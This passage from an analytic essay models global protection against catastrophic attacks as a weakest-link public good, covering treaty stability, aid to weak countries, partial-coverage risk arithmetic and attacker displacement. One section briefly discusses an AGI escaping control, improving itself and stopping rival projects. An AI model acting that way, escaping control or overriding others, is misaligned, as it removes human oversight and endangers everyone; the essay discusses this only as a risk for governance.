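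Barbieri and Malueg's formulas show how much this caution can reduce protection. In an example with two countries, protection is measured on a scale where a country that could guard for free would choose 1. Each country's cost lies between 0 and 1, and the chance that it is below c is the square root of c. Average protection is then 1/3 in the best equilibrium, but it would be 1/2 if each country knew the other's cost.

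Countries may therefore benefit from telling each other their costs before they decide how much to do. In the same model, countries that can report their exact costs have no reason to lie, and they do as well as they would with complete information. If they can say only whether their situation is favourable, they no longer report honestly. Governments keep much of what they know about threats secret, so the second case may be closer to real negotiations.

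### Treaties when countries differ

In *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, Caparrós and Finus ask which treaties would survive if countries could leave them at will. In their model, each country first decides whether to join. The members then choose the effort that is best for the group, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Caparrós and Finus assume that countries always reach the best available equilibrium, so the model leaves out the problem of trust.

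If all countries are alike, they don't need a treaty, because the level of protection each would choose for itself is also best for the group. If they differ and can't pay one another, no treaty that raises the level is stable. The level can rise only if the country that wants the least protection joins, but that country already has exactly as much as it wants, so it leaves because any increase makes it worse off.

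This result changes if members can compensate one another. Caparrós and Finus prove that there is then always a stable treaty that raises both the level of the good and the countries' total gains. In the published version, *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020), they conclude that differences between countries may even help cooperation. But the differences that make a treaty stable also tend to leave little for it to achieve.

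Suppose four countries each have a stake in protection, three with a stake of 10 and the fourth with a stake of 2. Each country's benefit is its stake multiplied by the common level of protection, and its cost is half the square of its own effort. A country left to itself would then choose an effort equal to its stake.

Without a treaty, all four countries stop at level 2. Level 8 would maximize their combined net benefit, adding 72. The three strong countries would gain 30 each and the weak one would lose 18, so they could easily compensate it. But each strong country could also leave and let the other two pay. The remaining three countries would still choose a level of about 7.3, and the one that left would be only about 1.6 worse off than if it had stayed and paid nothing. No strong country will therefore pay more than about 1.6 to stay, and three such payments total about 4.8, far less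 than the weak country's loss of 18. The treaty that survives joins the weak country to one strong country. It raises the level to 6, and the other two strong countries match that level without paying the weak one anything.

Now suppose three countries have a stake of 6 and one has a stake of 14, so the average is still 8. They start at level 6, and a treaty among all four raises it to 8. The three weaker countries lose 2 each and the strong one gains 14. The strong country willingly pays the others, because the level would otherwise drop back to 6. This treaty is stable, but it adds only 8 to the combined net benefit, compared with the 72 at stake in the first example.

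The story of the 195th country, in which a single laggard holds out among many keen countries, resembles the first example. A treaty can bring the largest gains in this situation, but each keen country is also most tempted to let another pay the laggard.

### Paying the weakest country or compelling it

Bostrom discusses global governance strong enough to make every state comply, but economists who work with the weakest-link model more often recommend helping the weakest country. In their model, that country does little because protection is expensive for it or because it has little to gain, and money can change both. *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) finds that everyone benefits if even one country's costs are likely to fall. The other countries can pay for that out of self-interest, because once raising their own dikes no longer helps,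 their money protects them most when it is spent on the weak country's dike.

The help can be money or the protection itself. *Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) compared the two. According to Caparrós and Finus's summary of this line of work, a gift of money can raise the level of protection and leave everyone better off, including the donor, if the countries' preferences differ enough. The case for money is stronger when the recipient can produce the protection more cheaply than the donor. But the recipient may spend part of the money on something else, which is harder to do with a finished dike. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) compared the two kinds of aid in the laboratory.

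Caparrós and Finus point out that help in kind also in effect turns a weakest-link good into a summation good. If the countries that contribute 10, 10, 10 and 1 can work on each other's dikes, their combined 31 units are enough for 7.75 everywhere. Similarly, a rich country could run the DNA screening for a poor country's firms, or train and equip its inspectors, so that the poor country's low contribution no longer limits everyone else's protection.

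Payment has limits that the model leaves out or treats lightly. The weak country in the four-country example would accept 18, but its consent is worth up to 90 to the other three, so it could hold out for much more. Countries that would have joined anyway might pretend to be reluctant in order to get paid too. Some governments refuse for reasons other than cost. One that rejects monitoring because its constitution protects privacy might not give up that protection for any sum the others would pay, and one that shelters attackers on purpose may want the weapons used. Compulsion is a serious option mainly in such cases, and it makes little sense when a government is willing to have its laboratories inspected but can't afford it.

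Barrett counts the securing of nuclear materials among the weakest-link goods in his table of global public goods, which AI Impacts reproduces. According to the table, countries have to agree on universal minimum standards for these goods, and in some cases somebody has to pay for others. He expects enforcement to be difficult unless countries only need to coordinate. The institutions he lists include consensus in the World Health Assembly and resolutions of the UN Security Council.

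### From a dike to an attacker

The coast of the island of Anarchia has a fixed length, and each owner knows which part is his. A country that wants to stop people from making weapons cannot list every route it must guard, because new methods open new routes. It could guard every known route and still leave a gap that nobody had thought of. Weak controls also matter less in countries where very few people would attempt an attack, or which lack a laboratory where one could be prepared, just as a low dike matters less on a stretch of coast that the sea seldom reaches.

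An attacker, unlike the sea, has to find the lowest point and be able to reach it. In Barbieri and Malueg's security example, the weakest-link rule holds only because the enemy goes to the least guarded source. If he picked one source at random, the chance of stopping him would be the average of the countries' separate chances, which is the summation rule divided by the number of countries.

A citizen on the island also can't protect his neighbour's stretch by building up his own, whereas strong countries can help protect others from attackers. Their intelligence services may hear of a plot abroad, their firms may refuse to ship a machine that a plotter needs, and a vaccine that one of them develops may save people everywhere. Measuring each country's contribution only by the quality of monitoring on its own soil leaves out this protection and makes the smallest contribution look more decisive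 than it is.

Brooks raises a more basic objection in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. He argues that in most of the examples economists give, people can also supply the good for themselves, so nobody is limited to the protection that the least careful person provides. An islander who doesn't trust his neighbours could stay dry by building a wall around his own slice. This would waste a lot of material, since ten such walls around ten equal slices would be about four times as long as the coast. Brooks concludes that we have to know how much cheaper joint protection is than private protection before we can call the islanders' failure to cooperate a serious problem.

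His objection applies to the last premise of the weakest-link argument, that nothing outside the haven stops the attack or contains the harm. A country can protect itself even when others don't if it can close its borders in time, or if it has stocks of protective masks and a way to make vaccines quickly. The strength of the objection depends on the threat. An island nation might keep out a virus that it notices early, but nobody has suggested a way for one country to protect itself alone from the hostile superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

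### Which rule fits AI safety and engineered pandemics

Some supporters of closer international cooperation think the weakest-link rule applies, at least approximately, to engineered pandemics and uncontrolled AI. For pandemics, they argue that dangerous viruses are getting easier to make and would spread everywhere. But they don't apply the rule to a world with much better defences, such as home tests that can detect any virus.

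The exception matters because defence against a pandemic consists of several tasks that follow different rules. Preventing a release may be close to the weakest-link rule. Inventing a vaccine is a best-shot good, since one success can serve everybody. Barrett classifies suppressing an outbreak at its source as single best effort, his name for best shot, and disease eradication as weakest link. Caparrós and Finus, however, list "curbing the spread of an epidemic" under weakest link. The two classifications don't necessarily conflict. One capable team may be enough to put out a small outbreak at its source, but once the disease has spread widely, any country that lets it circulate can reinfect the others.

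Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a single AI failure anywhere may be enough to cause a catastrophe. An artificial general intelligence (a system that can do most of what people can do) that escaped control and improved itself quickly could stop every other project that might oppose it. The country or group that cares least about safety is therefore the most likely to cause a catastrophe for everyone.

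But if the first such system settles everything, the leading developers' care matters most. A reckless country that is ten years behind would do no harm, because somebody else would build one first. Safety would then depend on the least careful of the few countries and companies that could be first. It could also become a best-shot good, since one careful developer might protect everybody if the first system were safe and could stop dangerous rivals. People who expect slower development, in which many groups build dangerous systems one after another, have more reason to worry about the least careful country in the world.

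AI Impacts breaks the problem down differently, considering a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligence. Solving the technical problems of giving such a system the right goals and keeping it under control would by itself be a best-shot good, like asteroid defence, because a country that solved them would benefit even if nobody else helped. Stopping a government from seizing the benefits for its own country or its leaders' allies is a separate problem. AI Impacts classes this as a good of "mutual restraint", Barrett's term for goods that countries provide by not doing something, such as not using nuclear weapons. The two problems are connected because governments that expect their rivals to seize the benefits may race, leaving less time for the technical work that one country could otherwise have done for everyone.

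Blomquist and colleagues apply all three of Hirshleifer's rules to AI safety. Breakthroughs in formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as intended) would be best-shot goods. Shared standards for assessing AI systems would depend on everyone's combined effort. Basic safety measures and monitoring would follow the weakest-link rule, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. They compare this with disease surveillance, which has to be worldwide because an outbreak starts in one place and then crosses borders.

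Shared harm alone doesn't justify the weakest-link label. The paper's discussion of standards includes a better reason, which is that developers may move their work to places with less burdensome rules ("regulatory flight"). If the most dangerous projects reliably did so, everyone's protection would depend on the laxest country's rules.

They also warn that a call for worldwide responsibility could distract from the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems. They note that most of the risks may come from a handful of countries, even though the consequences would reach everyone. A government that took the weakest-link label literally might send its experts to a country with no serious AI developer and neglect a powerful laboratory at home.

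The economists' advice to help the weakest also faces what Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Many safety measures require advanced AI skills or improve the systems they are applied to, so a country that shares them may also spread the abilities it fears. Giving away dike-building equipment carries no comparable risk, because it doesn't make the sea rise. Blomquist and colleagues consider some kinds of help easier to separate from such abilities, including tools that detect harmful content, procedures for responding to incidents, and mechanisms for shutting a system down.

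## Probability calculations: what partial coverage buys when attackers stay put

The weakest-link rule applies to attackers who search for the least guarded country. If would-be attackers act only from the country where they already live, a short calculation gives the value of partial coverage.

Let L be the number of attempts per year, worldwide, that would succeed if nobody interfered. People who would bungle the job anyway don't count towards L. A share c of these attempts begins in covered places, where the authorities stop each one with probability q. They therefore stop L × c × q attempts a year, and the rate of successful attacks falls from L to

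L(1 − cq)

If attempts come independently of one another and at a steady rate, the chance that at least one succeeds within T years is

1 − exp(−L(1 − cq)T)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The average wait for the first success is 1/(L(1 − cq)) years. Only the first success matters, because by assumption it is a catastrophe for everyone.

The rate can also be worked out country by country. If L<sub>i</sub> attempts a year begin in country i, and its authorities stop each with probability q<sub>i</sub>, the world's rate is

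L<sub>1</sub>(1 − q<sub>1</sub>) + L<sub>2</sub>(1 − q<sub>2</sub>) + ... + L<sub>n</sub>(1 − q<sub>n</sub>)

This is a sum over countries, so a country that improves its monitoring prevents the same number of attacks per year whatever its neighbours do, and a haven matters in proportion to the number of attackers who live there. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest q would instead set the rate for the whole world. Suppose that without any monitoring the world would see an average of one successful attack every ten years, that attackers are equally common per person everywhere, and that 194 countries stop 99 percent of attempts while one has no monitoring. The ten-year risk is then about 1 percent if that country is Iceland and 17 percent if it is India. With no monitoring anywhere, it would be 63 percent.

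The weakest-link argument still partly holds in this model. The world survives ten years only if no attack succeeds in any country, so its chance of survival is the product of each country's chance of avoiding a successful attack. If one country's chance is close to zero, so is the world's, however good monitoring is elsewhere. But the haven's chance gets that low only if it has many attackers of its own.

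### Few attackers and many attackers

Nobody knows the true values of L, c and q for any weapon, though evidence on how hard weapons are to make can narrow the range for some of them, so the values in the table are illustrative. The table gives the risk of catastrophe within ten years, with the average wait in brackets, if the authorities stop 99 percent of attempts wherever they have coverage.

| Attempts per year (L) | No coverage | 95 percent coverage | Universal coverage |
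|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63% (10 years) | 5.8% (168 years) | 1.0% (1,000 years) |
| 1 | nearly 100% (1 year) | 45% (17 years) | 9.5% (100 years) |
| 10 | nearly 100% (5 weeks) | 99.7% (20 months) | 63% (10 years) |
| 100 | nearly 100% (under 4 days) | nearly 100% (61 days) | nearly 100% (1 year) |

With one attempt every ten years, covering 95 percent of attackers reduces the risk by 57 percentage points, and covering the rest reduces it by another 5. The last 5 percent of attackers account for most of the remaining risk, since covering them would lengthen the average wait for a catastrophe from 168 years to 1,000. The no-value claim is therefore plainly false in this row, although the necessity claim is true.

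With a hundred attempts a year, 95 percent coverage lengthens the average wait for a catastrophe from under four days to about two months, and a catastrophe within the year remains almost certain. Universal coverage also fails at this rate unless enforcement is nearly perfect. If the authorities everywhere stop 99 percent of attempts, one still succeeds each year on average. To hold the ten-year risk near 10 percent, they would have to stop about 99.99 percent. A government that expected this many attempts would need to make the weapon harder to build or its effects easier to survive, because getting the last country to sign wouldn't be enough.

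The row with ten attempts a year is the best case for the no-value claim. Coverage of 95 percent barely lowers the ten-year risk, and covering the last 5 percent then cuts it by more than a third. So the no-value claim can be nearly true over a given period even if no attacker moves. This happens only when the haven alone produces several successful attacks per decade but the leaks in the covered countries are still few enough to survive.

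### Sotos's model of biotechnology

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used a model of this kind to ask how long a civilization can last once many people are able to end it. Sotos, a physician, assumes that E people, groups or states have the means, and that each will use it in any given year with probability P. The chance that civilization survives y years is

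(1 − P)<sup>Ey</sup>

When P is small, this is approximately exp(−EPy), so E × P corresponds to L with no coverage. The risk reaches 50 percent after about 0.7/(E × P) years, which is the median wait.

Sotos thinks a few new inventions in biotechnology could quickly raise E to 10,000. If P were one in ten million, the risk would reach 1 percent after about ten years and 50 percent after about 700. He also imagines hospitals around the world employing a million people who engineer viruses every working day to treat patients. P would then have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk to 1 percent per decade, and he suspects human nature may not allow a P that low.

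Sotos based his estimate of E on PubMed, the database of medical research. Between 2008 and 2015, about 1.56 million different author names appeared on papers indexed under "genetic techniques", and roughly 180,000 of them appeared on at least five. He concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms. He has no comparable count for P. If all 180,000 frequent authors had the means and P were one in ten million, the median wait would be about 39 years, but with P at one in a billion it would be about 3,900. The paper's main result, a median survival time of decades to centuries, therefore depends heavily on P, which nobody has measured.

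The model also assumes that attackers act independently, that E and P stay constant, that the weapon never fails and that its first use ends civilization. It represents defences only as a reduction in E. A civilization would gain a lot from much less than pervasive and perfect surveillance, although Sotos remarks that nobody knows whether anything short of that could bring P down to zero. In his bleakest example, a thousand people each have a one in a thousand chance per year of using the weapon. The median time until someone uses it is about eight months, and the chance of surviving 25 years is below one in a billion. If the authorities covered 95 percent of these people and stopped 99 percent of their attempts, the chance of surviving 25 years would be about 23 percent.

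Sotos also suggests that such weapons may explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a galaxy full of planets shows no sign of other civilizations. In one of his examples, only one civilization in 10<sup>24</sup> is still communicating after 56,000 years. But *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) finds that, with scientific uncertainty properly accounted for, it wouldn't be surprising if humanity had always been alone. It concludes that the paradox gives no reason for pessimism about human survival. The lack of any sign of other civilizations is therefore poor evidence that E × P is large.

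Uncertainty about P also changes the forecast. Sotos says that his model gives the best case for any average P, and that letting P vary would only lower the chance of survival. That is right if individuals differ around a known average, but can be wrong if the average itself is unknown. A rate of 0.1 attacks a year gives a 37 percent chance of surviving ten years. If the rate is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the average is still 0.1, but the chance of survival is 57 percent because there is a 50 percent chance that there are no attackers.

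### Well-meaning people and reluctant countries

Similar arithmetic applies to people who don't want to harm anyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of the twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the costs and goes ahead, and everybody gets the colder climate. If each of N agents has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful project to be good, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

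1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

In the numerical example, p is about 16 percent. With four agents, the chance of the mistake is about 50 percent, and removing one lowers it to 40. With twenty agents, it is 97 percent, and removing one lowers it only to 96. As with attackers, restraining one more agent helps a lot when there are few and hardly at all when there are many.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest different remedies, though. The agents could share their information, or each could demand a larger expected benefit before acting alone. These remedies work because everyone in the model wants what is best for all. They would not stop a person who wants to start a pandemic, who would not be deterred by learning that nineteen others think it a bad idea.

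The paper also covers the reverse situation, in which one agent can block something that requires everyone, such as a treaty that takes effect only when every signatory has ratified it. Universal coverage is such a project. If each of 195 countries had an independent 1 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refused would be 86 percent. Real refusals aren't independent, since countries follow their allies and rivals, but a safety plan that needs all 195 to agree is risky even when each country is very likely to say yes.

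### Halving the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. This seems to count against partial coverage, because if removing half of the attackers reduces the risk so little, covering half of the world might not reduce it much either.

His reason is that nobody knows how destructive a future weapon will be. If each attacker could kill a million people, it would take about 1,200 attackers to reach his threshold of 15 percent of the world's population, but only twelve if each could kill a hundred million. Bostrom uses a roughly log-uniform distribution, which treats each order of magnitude, such as the range from one million to ten million, as equally likely.

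He doesn't show how he gets from there to 5 or 10 percent, but one can reconstruct the calculation. Suppose the number of attackers required is log-uniform over D orders of magnitude, and the world has just as many attackers as the most demanding weapon in that range would require. Devastation is then certain whichever weapon appears. Halving the number of attackers prevents it only if the weapon requires more than half of the maximum. On a logarithmic scale, the stretch from half the maximum to the maximum has a length of log<sub>10</sub> 2, or 0.30. The probability that the requirement falls there is

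0.30/D

This comes to 10 percentage points if D is 3 and 5 points if D is 6, which matches Bostrom's two figures.

Covering 95 percent of attackers perfectly would cut their number twentyfold. Since log<sub>10</sub> 20 is 1.30, this lowers the risk by 1.30/D, or 43 percentage points if D is 3 and 22 if D is 6. Bostrom's prior therefore does not support the claim that partial coverage has no value. Under that prior, large cuts in the number of attackers look worthwhile, although small ones look feeble.

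These results assume that nobody moves to escape the coverage, and they depend on the initial number of attackers. If that number is well above the range, the first cuts don't reduce the risk. For example, suppose the residual is 8,000 people, the low end of what Bostrom finds plausible, no weapon would require more than 1,200 of them, and D is 3. Halving the residual to 4,000 then removes no risk, and a twentyfold cut to 400 removes 16 percentage points instead of 43. If the number starts inside the range, each halving still removes 0.30/D (until it reaches the bottom), but the initial risk is smaller, so this is a larger fraction of it.

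Bostrom argues that when a weapon lets one person devastate the world, shrinking the residual doesn't help unless it shrinks to zero. That is true if every member would attack as soon as they could. The rate model is less discouraging because it accounts for how long it takes for an attack to happen. If such people seldom make a serious attempt, cutting their number to a twentieth makes the wait for the first successful attack about twenty times as long.

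The same kind of uncertainty can go into the rate model. Suppose that L could be anything from one attempt in a thousand years to a thousand attempts a year, with each order of magnitude equally likely, and that the authorities stop 99 percent of attempts wherever they have coverage. The average ten-year risk is then about 71 percent without coverage, 50 percent with 95 percent coverage and 38 percent with universal coverage. Someone with no idea how many attackers there are should therefore expect the first 95 percent of coverage to remove about 20 points of risk and the last 5 percent to remove about 13, which is far more than a twentieth of the total reduction. That is a respectable argument for pressing the last countries to join, and it doesn't depend on the no-value claim.

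### An attack as a chain of steps

So far, the model has treated an attempt as a single event in one place. A real attacker has to learn a method, get materials, make the weapon and deliver it. He needs every step, so his chance of success is the product of his chances at each one, and he fails if any of them is zero. The attacker therefore has a weakest-link problem too, and defenders can stop him by blocking one indispensable step everywhere it occurs, even if nobody watches the others.

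Suppose a haven has no checks, but a weapon requires an ingredient that only five countries make. Those five check their customers and catch 90 percent of bad orders. Only a tenth of the haven's attackers get the ingredient, so the risk from the haven falls by 90 percent even though its government has done nothing.

The checks also catch some of the attackers whom police in other countries would have missed. In the earlier case of one attempt every ten years, 95 percent coverage left a ten-year risk of 5.8 percent. Adding the five-country check lowers that risk to about 0.6 percent, which is below the 1 percent that universal coverage achieves alone. The check requires the cooperation of five particular countries, which may be much easier to get than that of all 195.

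This result assumes that the five countries' checks are independent of the police work elsewhere. If the people who fool the police are also good at fooling suppliers, the two layers together stop fewer attacks than the multiplication implies. The tenfold cut also assumes that a refused customer gives up or gets arrested. If he can try ten times under different names, and each order has a 10 percent chance of getting through, he has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. He might also steal the ingredient or find a substitute, in which case the step is not indispensable.

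Bostrom calls restrictions on materials and equipment "a great way to mitigate some kinds" of threats, but says they don't work if too many parts of the economy need the ingredients, or if the ingredients are as common as the glass and metal in "easy nukes". The ingredients of real nuclear weapons are much scarcer. Sotos counts someone towards E only if that person can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale. He notes that bomb designs are comparatively well known, yet he puts E for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Almost everyone else lacks the weapons, so the spread of the designs has hardly changed the number.

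*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) also models an attack as several steps. With one plausible set of inputs, it gives a 29 percent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. BASIC's *The P[b(j)] of Proliferation*, a think tank's post about the article, lists some of the inputs. Bunn assumed that two groups might plausibly try, and that each had a 30 percent chance per year of attempting to acquire a weapon or the material for one, which makes about six attempts in a decade. A 29 percent risk then implies that about 6 percent of attempts get through all the later steps. If governments halved the attackers' chance of success at any one of those steps, the ten-year risk would drop to about 16 percent.

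Bunn warns that nobody can calculate the true risk reliably. He cites informed estimates of the chance of an attack on a major city within a decade, which range from 1 to 50 percent. He offers the model as a way to make assumptions explicit and to compare policies. No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon in the twenty years since the article appeared, but that doesn't settle the matter, because a risk of 29 percent per decade would produce two decades without an attack about half the time.

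### When bought time has value

If the rate of successful attacks stays above zero forever, a catastrophe will eventually happen. Partial coverage and imperfect universal coverage can then only delay it. The delay may still be worth having. Bostrom observes that if devastation were unavoidable, many people would prefer it to happen after they and their loved ones had died. An average wait of 168 years instead of 10 would spare most people now alive.

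Delay is worth much more if a vaccine or other defence that will end the danger is on its way, because then only the risk before it is ready matters. With ten attempts a year, 95 percent coverage hardly changes the risk over a decade. But if the defence is a year away, the same coverage cuts the risk of a catastrophe before it is ready from nearly 100 percent to 45 percent. With a hundred attempts a year and a defence a month away, coverage cuts that risk from nearly 100 percent to 39 percent.

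The gain depends on L × S, the average number of attacks that would succeed before the defence is ready if nobody interfered. At 95 percent coverage and 99 percent interception, the gain is greatest when this number is about three. Coverage then raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 5 percent to 84 percent. If the number is 0.1, the world would probably have been safe anyway, and coverage adds about 9 percentage points. If it is 100, coverage adds almost nothing because about six attacks still succeed on average.

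Bostrom describes a case in which a short delay could be especially useful. When a dangerous technology first appears, it may be so difficult that only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use it. Screening applicants to those laboratories more closely could then noticeably reduce the risk for the first few years, giving governments time to prepare more lasting measures before the technology becomes easy enough for others to use. Such screening would cover only a small share of the population, but in those years it would cover nearly everyone able to use the technology.

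Sotos is less hopeful about defences. Unless doctors can vaccinate everyone in advance, somebody has to detect the attack, identify the germ, and develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy before the disease takes hold. There might also be a long series of different weapons, so holding off the first would only leave the world facing the second. If biology allowed a million kinds of attack and each took a year to counter, civilization could remain exposed for a million years.

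He suggests comparing the time it takes for the risk to reach 1 percent with the time it takes to develop a defence. In his example of 10,000 people with a one-in-ten-million chance each, the risk reaches 1 percent in about ten years. Coverage of 95 percent would lengthen this to about 170 years, which gives slow medical research far more time.

Those figures assume that E, the number of capable people, stays constant. Sotos shows that if E grows by 1 percent a year, a median wait of 600 years shrinks to about 190. Growth also reduces the number of years that coverage adds. In the example with 10,000 people, 95 percent coverage lengthens the median wait from about 700 years to 11,600 if E is constant, but only from about 135 years to 273 if E grows by 2 percent a year.

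With faster growth, coverage mostly delays the danger by a fixed period. If better tools doubled L every year, covering 95 percent of attackers would delay any given rate of successful attacks by about four years. Covering the remaining 5 percent would add about two and a half years to the delay.

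## Strategic models and attack data: attackers who move to the least guarded place

An attacker who knows that the police at home are watching may move to a country with less monitoring, which criminologists call displacement. If no attackers move, the benefits of each country's monitoring add up. But if all attackers know how good the monitoring is in every country and can move freely, they will all go where they are least likely to be caught. The interception rate for the whole world will then equal the lowest rate of any country.

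Most cases will fall somewhere in between. Let m be the share of would-be attackers in covered places who move to a haven, and keep L, c and q for the yearly number of attempts, the share that begins in covered places and the chance of stopping one there. A share 1 − c of the attempts begins in the haven anyway, and a further cm moves there. The remaining c(1 − m) stay where they are, and a fraction 1 − q of those get through. The rate of successful attacks is therefore

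L[(1 − c) + cm + c(1 − m)(1 − q)]

which simplifies to L[1 − cq(1 − m)]. Without movement, coverage stops a share cq of all attacks. With movement, it stops (1 − m) times as many, so if a tenth of the attackers move, coverage prevents a tenth fewer attacks. The table gives the ten-year risk of catastrophe with 95 percent coverage and 99 percent interception.

| Share who move (m) | One attempt every ten years | One attempt a year |
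|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 45% |
| 10% | 14% | 78% |
| 50% | 41% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 60% | nearly 100% |
| 100% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| No coverage at all | 63% | nearly 100% |

When attempts are rare, the claim that partial coverage has no value holds only if almost all attackers in covered places move to uncovered ones. About 86 percent would have to move before coverage reduced the risk of catastrophe by less than 5 percentage points. With one attempt a year, only about a quarter would have to move, although coverage would still lengthen the average wait for a catastrophe from one year to more than three.

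The last country also matters more when attackers can move. With one attempt every ten years, closing the haven lowers the risk by only about 5 percentage points if nobody moves, but by 40 if half of the attackers elsewhere would move there, because closing it leaves them nowhere to go.

Better monitoring can also drive attackers to the haven, which can cancel its benefit. If the authorities in covered countries stop half of all attempts and no attackers move, the ten-year risk is 41 percent. If the authorities then raise their success rate to 99 percent and half of the attackers respond by moving to the haven, the risk is still 41 percent.

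Attackers can move to the least guarded place only if they know where the monitoring is. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, mention LoJack, a hidden tracking device for stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so they can't choose one without it, and each device protects other people's cars too. Hidden monitoring has the same advantage, but a country can hardly hide that it has no rules on DNA orders.

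### Pushing the attack next door

Economists began to model such choices when they studied terrorism. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) restates a model that Todd Sandler and Harvey Lapan published in 1988. In the model, two countries face the same terrorist group. Each country decides separately how much to spend on guarding, which determines the chance that an attack on its soil will fail. The terrorists then attack wherever they expect to gain most, or nowhere if neither country seems worth attacking.

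A country that guards itself better makes an attack less likely at home and more likely abroad. If an attack in one of two countries hurts nobody from the other, each tries to be better guarded than the other. Both overspend, and a determined group still attacks one of them. Sharing intelligence can make matters worse, because each country may use what it learns to push the attack onto the other.

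The result changes if an attack anywhere is equally dangerous to everyone. A country then gains nothing by driving the attacker abroad. But it still ignores the benefit its guarding brings to foreigners, so according to Sandler and Arce, countries that decide separately guard too little. A contagious germ fits this version better, so governments would have no motive to drive its makers into a neighbouring country, though they might still do it by accident.

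Such a weapon also weakens one motive for offering a haven, if the host government knows about it. Sandler and Arce describe governments that let a terrorist group operate undisturbed as long as its attacks do them no harm. That bargain makes sense with a group that bombs embassies elsewhere, but it can't protect a government from a germ that will spread back across its border.

In Sandler and Lapan's model, the terrorists can move freely between two countries, but they may still attack the better guarded one if they want to hit it much more than the other. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) analyses this choice for a defender who guards two sites without knowing which one the attacker prefers. The attacker sees the defences, multiplies each site's value to him by his chance of success there, and attacks the site with the higher result. If his chance is 10 percent at one site and 50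 percent at the other, he attacks the better guarded site when he values it more than five times as much. If the defender cuts the 10 percent to 5 percent, the attacker has to value that site more than ten times as much.

A defender can therefore guard a minor site too well. If nobody will attack it, some attackers go to a more valuable site instead, and the defender might do better to spend less on the minor site even if she has no other use for the money. Bier also finds that the defender prefers to show her defences openly, because this lets her steer attackers towards sites where they do less harm. This benefit disappears when a successful attack does the same worldwide harm wherever it begins. The defender then cares only about the chance that an attack succeeds, and a visible gap attracts attackers to the place where that chance is highest.

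### Spreading a limited defence

In *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009), a defender has to commit resources before the attacker chooses a target. The defender's best plan is to make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. Suppose that three unguarded sites are worth 10, 6 and 2 to an attacker, and that each unit of defence lowers the value of one site by 1. A defender with six units should spend four on the first site, which brings it down to 6, and then one more on each of the first two. The attacker can now gain 5 at either of them. The third site needs no protection because it is worth only 2, which is less than 5.

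Even if an attacker sees everything and moves freely, not every gap is fatal, because some, such as a country without laboratories, are of little use to him. But if a haven has everything he needs and the defender has no authority there, more guarding in the defender's own country can't reduce what the attacker expects to gain by going there.

When attackers move to the least guarded place, the defender should look for measures that work wherever they go. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, compares two settings. In the first, guarding one site does nothing for the others. In the second, the defender can also spend on border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed. He also considers threats that can be natural or deliberate, such as disease outbreaks. A public health service that can contain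 a natural epidemic also helps against a germ from a haven, so part of its cost would be justified even if nobody attacked.

Finding the attackers before they strike protects everyone too, but each country may leave the job to others. In an example from Sandler and Arce, an operation against a terrorist group costs the country that carries it out 6 and gives both the United States and the European Union a benefit of 4. Either would lose 2 by acting alone, so neither acts, although each would gain 2 if both did. If the United States is the terrorists' favourite target and its own operation gives it a benefit of 8, the benefit exceeds the cost and it acts alone. A country that feels especially threatened may therefore protect others without a universal agreement.

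### One attacker on many fronts

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, give the most pessimistic model, in which a defender has to hold every front and the attacker needs to win only one. They find that the defender gains nothing from the contest if there are many fronts, even with an advantage on each, and that he sometimes surrenders without a fight. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, restate the formulas and prove that there is only one equilibrium.

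In this model, both sides decide at the same time how much to spend on each front, and each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total spending there. Suppose there are four fronts, the defender values holding all of them at 200, and the attacker values a breakthrough at 40. The defender spends about 16 on each front and the attacker about 3. The defender has a five in six chance of holding any one front but only a 48 percent chance of holding all four.

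The defender sometimes gives up when success is worth less to him than n − 1 times the attacker's prize, where n is the number of fronts. If the attacker's prize rises to 80, the defender abandons all four fronts one time in six, and his average gain after costs is zero. If each of the world's 195 countries were a front, he would defend them every time only if he valued safety at least 194 times as highly as the attacker valued a catastrophe.

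This result supports the no-value claim less strongly than it appears to, because a net gain of zero does not mean zero protection. In the example with a prize of 80, the defender still holds all four fronts about 26 percent of the time, but he gains nothing overall because the defence costs as much as it is worth to him.

The attackers can't see the defences, so the result also doesn't come from them looking for the weakest place. In equilibrium they attack every front at once, because the first unit of effort on a front adds more than the next. A terrorist organization with many cells might do this, but five people who need a year and a laboratory to make one germ can't start in 195 countries at the same time.

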